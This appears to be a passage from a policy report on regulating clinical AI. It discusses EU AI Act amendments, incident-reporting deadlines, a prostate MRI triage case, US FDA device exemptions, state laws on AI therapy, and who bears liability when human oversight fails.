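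The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The standards were indeed late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and have since published one standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. A hospital trying to follow Article 14 today would find no agreed standard for what effective oversight involves. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and leave the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

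Some systems will be exempt even after 2028. If a maker puts a scan reader on the market in June 2028 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules will not apply to it, and the maker can keep selling the same model to new hospitals. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, so the exemption's reach may depend on whether public hospitals count as public authorities. The exemption spares hospitals from replacing equipment that works. But it gives makers a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements, a poor incentive for software that may need retraining when scanners or patients change.

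The European Commission could also narrow the AI Act's rules for medical devices before they apply. By August 2027, it must specify where existing product laws already protect people equally well, so that makers can skip the matching parts of the Act. It may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. Shojaei and colleagues find that the Medical Device Regulation has no specific requirement for human oversight, so it would be hard to justify dropping Article 14 on the grounds that existing law already gives equal protection.

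The European Commission (2025) has proposed a second change that could go further, a revision of the device rules that would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. In July, lawmakers moved machinery to a part of that list where Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly. If they did the same with medical devices, hospitals would no longer have to assign competent overseers for most clinical AI, unless the device rules required it.

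One training duty is already in force, but the July amendments weakened it. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Reporting harm under two sets of rules

Under the AI Act, the maker of an AI system must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. But paragraph 10 on the European Commission's *Article 73* page limits this duty for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. If an AI device injures a patient, the maker reports it under the Medical Device Regulation instead.

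The device rules set similar deadlines, which Shojaei and colleagues give as two days for a serious threat to public health, ten for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 for other serious incidents. One fault can require both kinds of report. If an AI scan reader missed cancers mainly in one ethnic group, the missed cancers would be reported under the device rules and the possible discrimination under the AI Act.

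A hospital must report a serious incident "immediately" to the AI system's maker, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance about these reports in autumn 2025, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the maker doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the hospital, according to another law firm, Freshfields. For a medical device, these duties under the AI Act would apparently cover only breaches of fundamental rights, so a hospital that can't reach the maker after a patient is harmed should contact the device authority itself.

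Under the draft, an indirect causal link between the AI and the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, which gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example. If a doctor relies on a wrong result and the patient is harmed, the maker presumably has to report the harm even though the doctor made the final decision.

These reporting procedures are too slow to protect the next patient. Under the AI Act, a maker could report on day 15 and the authority could take another seven days to act, so a faulty system might run for 22 days without anyone missing a deadline. The clock also starts only when the maker or hospital learns of the incident, so the deadlines don't shorten the time it takes to detect one. The hospital's duty to suspend the system is much more useful for stopping harm quickly.

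### A prostate scan that no radiologist reads

Shojaei and colleagues apply both sets of rules to an AI system that looks for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. The system sorts patients into three groups. Radiologists read the scans of patients who probably have cancer and of those the system classifies as clear with lower confidence. If it classifies a scan as clear with high confidence, its result becomes the final diagnosis.

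Shojaei and colleagues divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Override the AI | Hospital staff using the system | A radiologist, who reads the scan |
| Record what happened | The hospital records outputs, overrides and reasons; the maker keeps technical documentation for ten years | The maker, and authorities on request |
| Raise a suspected serious incident | The hospital | The maker and the authority |
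| File the formal report | The maker | The national authority for medical devices |
| Investigate and correct the fault | The maker, using the hospital's evidence | The authority, and users through a safety notice |

Anyone using the system should be able to override it by sending a scan to a radiologist, for example if the patient moved and blurred the image. But when the AI has confidently cleared a patient, somebody first has to notice a reason to intervene. The MRI operator might see a poor image, or a urologist might have new test results that don't fit the AI's assessment. If the image looks normal and nobody has new information, the patient goes home without a doctor having seen the scan.

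If an AI clears a man's prostate scan in January and a biopsy finds significant cancer in November, Shojaei and colleagues would count the delayed diagnosis as an incident. They count any missed or delayed diagnosis of such a cancer this way, and say that a cluster of them should be reported as a suspected serious incident. To investigate, the maker needs to know which version of the software read the scan, what confidence level it reported and whether anyone questioned the result. Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the hospital kept them only for the minimum, it could have deleted this man's log in July. Because prostate cancer can take years to come to light, a suitable period would be several years.

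During the investigation, hospital staff should preserve the evidence and not repair the software themselves. They can still protect patients by switching off the automatic clearing and sending every scan to a radiologist, which leaves the software unchanged for the investigators.

The device rules also cover problems that are too small to report one by one. The maker must report a significant increase in minor incidents, such as the AI finding the right patients but marking the wrong part of the prostate more often than before. The AI Act has no equivalent, so the older device rules are stronger on gradual decline. The hospital doesn't file these trend reports, but the maker can't detect the trend unless radiologists record the errors.

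The hardest question is how many of the cleared scans a person should read. Shojaei and colleagues note that "human oversight" could mean checking each result or checking that the system works properly. They favour the second for this system, because having a radiologist read every scan would cancel out the saving. They suggest reading a random sample.

The sample might have to be large. In one cited study, this kind of triage reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%. At a hospital that performs 2,000 prostate MRIs a year, that would leave 250 scans unread by a radiologist. If radiologists checked a random 50 of them and found no missed cancer, as many as 13 of the 250 could still plausibly contain one. Pooling samples from ten similar hospitals would give 500 checked scans. If none of those showed a missed cancer, the plausible maximum would fall to about 0.6% of unread scans. The maker is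 better placed than any one hospital to organise this.

### When US decision software counts as a device

In the United States, federal reporting duties depend on whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the maker must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that it may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The maker must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the maker, and a serious injury to the maker. It doesn't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and doctors' offices are exempt from all of these duties.

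These rules leave a gap for near misses. If a nurse notices that an AI has recommended ten times the right dose and blocks the dose, the hospital has no federal duty to tell anyone, although the same software may be making the same mistake elsewhere. The software's maker would have to report the malfunction only if it learned of it.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. The software must give recommendations to health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its advice. The professional must not be meant to "rely primarily" on that advice. The exemption doesn't cover AI that reads scans or software that advises patients directly. The FDA's 2022 guidance also treated an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. The agency relaxed its guidance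 in January 2026. It said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

The exemption is based on the assumption that a professional who can check the software's reasons will do so. The physicians in Chanda's experiment could read the AI's sources, and they still sometimes gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Software can therefore meet the legal test while its users defer to it. Exempt software is also not subject to FDA review before sale or to the federal duty to report harm, so a hospital that uses it needs its own way to find and record mistakes.

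A therapy chatbot that claims to treat depression is a device, but the FDA generally doesn't regulate low-risk products that promise only to reduce stress or encourage healthy habits. A company can therefore influence which rules it faces by how it words its claims, even if people with severe depression use the product either way. When an FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, the agency had not authorised any.

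### Federal law and AI prescribing

Utah could waive its own licensing rules for Doctronic, but not federal law. The federal drug statute requires a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law", which an AI is not. This may be one reason a physician's name appears on every Doctronic renewal. A court may eventually have to decide whether a named physician who never sees the request satisfies the statute.

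The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state permits this and the FDA has authorised the system. As introduced, the bill doesn't require a human to monitor the prescriptions.

Doctronic's AI deals with patients, so it doesn't fit a device-law exemption written for software that advises professionals. The company could argue that renewing a prescription is the practice of medicine, which states regulate. That argument is stronger while a physician approves each renewal, because the AI is then helping a doctor to practise, and it becomes weaker in the later phases.

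### State laws on AI therapy

Illinois passed one of the strictest state laws in August 2025. Under the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only a licensed professional may provide therapy, and the professional may not let AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". AI may draft recommendations or treatment plans, but they need "review and approval by the licensed professional". AI may also help with notes and scheduling, but a therapist who uses it to record or transcribe a session needs the client's written consent. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

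Illinois law requires a human in the loop for treatment plans but bans AI therapy conversations, however closely someone monitors them. Even though Jacobson read every message, Therabot would not have been a lawful therapy service there. Grow Therapy's coach would also be hard to reconcile with the ban, though the company might argue that coaching isn't therapy.

The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that makes no such claim may therefore fall outside it, even if someone confides in it regularly. This gap is the law's main weakness, because it could push people from a coach that alerts their therapist to a chatbot with no therapist involved. But the law does stop companies from selling unproven software as a replacement for a clinician, and a ban is far easier to enforce than a rule about the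 quality of monitoring.

Other states made different choices in 2025:

- **Nevada** barred companies from claiming that an AI can provide professional mental health care, and from offering systems programmed to provide it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but must review what it produces.
- **Utah** allows mental health chatbots but makes them disclose that they are AI. A company gains some legal protection if it files a written safety policy, which must cover how it responds to a risk of harm.
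- **California** requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service. The law leaves out bots used only for customer service, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

California's law covers many of the conversations that Illinois's doesn't, but a company can meet the referral requirement by showing the user a crisis line. The law doesn't require the company to have anyone read the conversation or check whether the user got help.

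### Who pays when the check fails

The traditional view is that the clinician is responsible as the last check before the patient. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, took this position in 2024. US courts have long applied a related idea to prescription drugs and many devices, usually letting a maker meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient.

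There are good reasons for this view. The clinician can examine the patient, may know things that aren't in the record and is trained to recognise bad advice. A clinician who may have to answer for a mistake also has more reason to read the advice carefully. And the patient can hold an identifiable person to account, instead of facing a hospital and a software company that blame each other.

According to HIFA's summary of their 2026 Lancet viewpoint, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that current rules make individuals responsible while hiding the role of institutions. They propose moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI tools. They would also give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and treat the AI as one voice among several in a clinical discussion.

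The experiments on reviewers support the case against letting organisations shift liability to clinicians. The doctors in Biro's experiment missed most of the planted errors, and they are unlikely to have all been careless. Fear of a lawsuit might make a doctor read more slowly, but it can't give them more time, and it may lead them to reject good advice. The organisation decides how many outputs each person reviews, where to set the alert threshold and whether to measure missed errors. If it can pass liability for mistakes on to the clinician, it has less reason to make these decisions well.

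Abulibdeh and colleagues also warn that in many low- and middle-income countries, oversight that depends on a clinician always being available is "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing". For example, a clinician who sees 60 patients in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If checking an AI's advice adds two minutes to each visit, the clinician can see only 48, and 12 people go home without care. Whether the checks are worth it depends on how often they prevent serious harm. A rule requiring them for every patient would prevent the clinic from making that judgement and reserving checks for high-risk medicines and very sick children.

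Moving all liability to organisations would go too far, though. A doctor who has 20 minutes, a clear warning on the screen and a patient who is obviously getting worse should still answer for approving the wrong drug. A fairer test would be whether a competent clinician could have caught the error with the time and information the organisation provided. That test would also give hospitals a reason to keep records of reviewers' workloads, since they would need them to defend themselves.

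Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes the hospital responsible for choosing and supporting its overseers, but a fine for breaking it doesn't compensate the patient. The revised EU directive on product liability, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It lets an injured patient claim against the maker without proving that it was careless, but the patient still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive would therefore help a patient injured by faulty software much more than one injured because a hospital gave a single nurse too many alerts. The second patient would still have to bring a negligence claim under national law.
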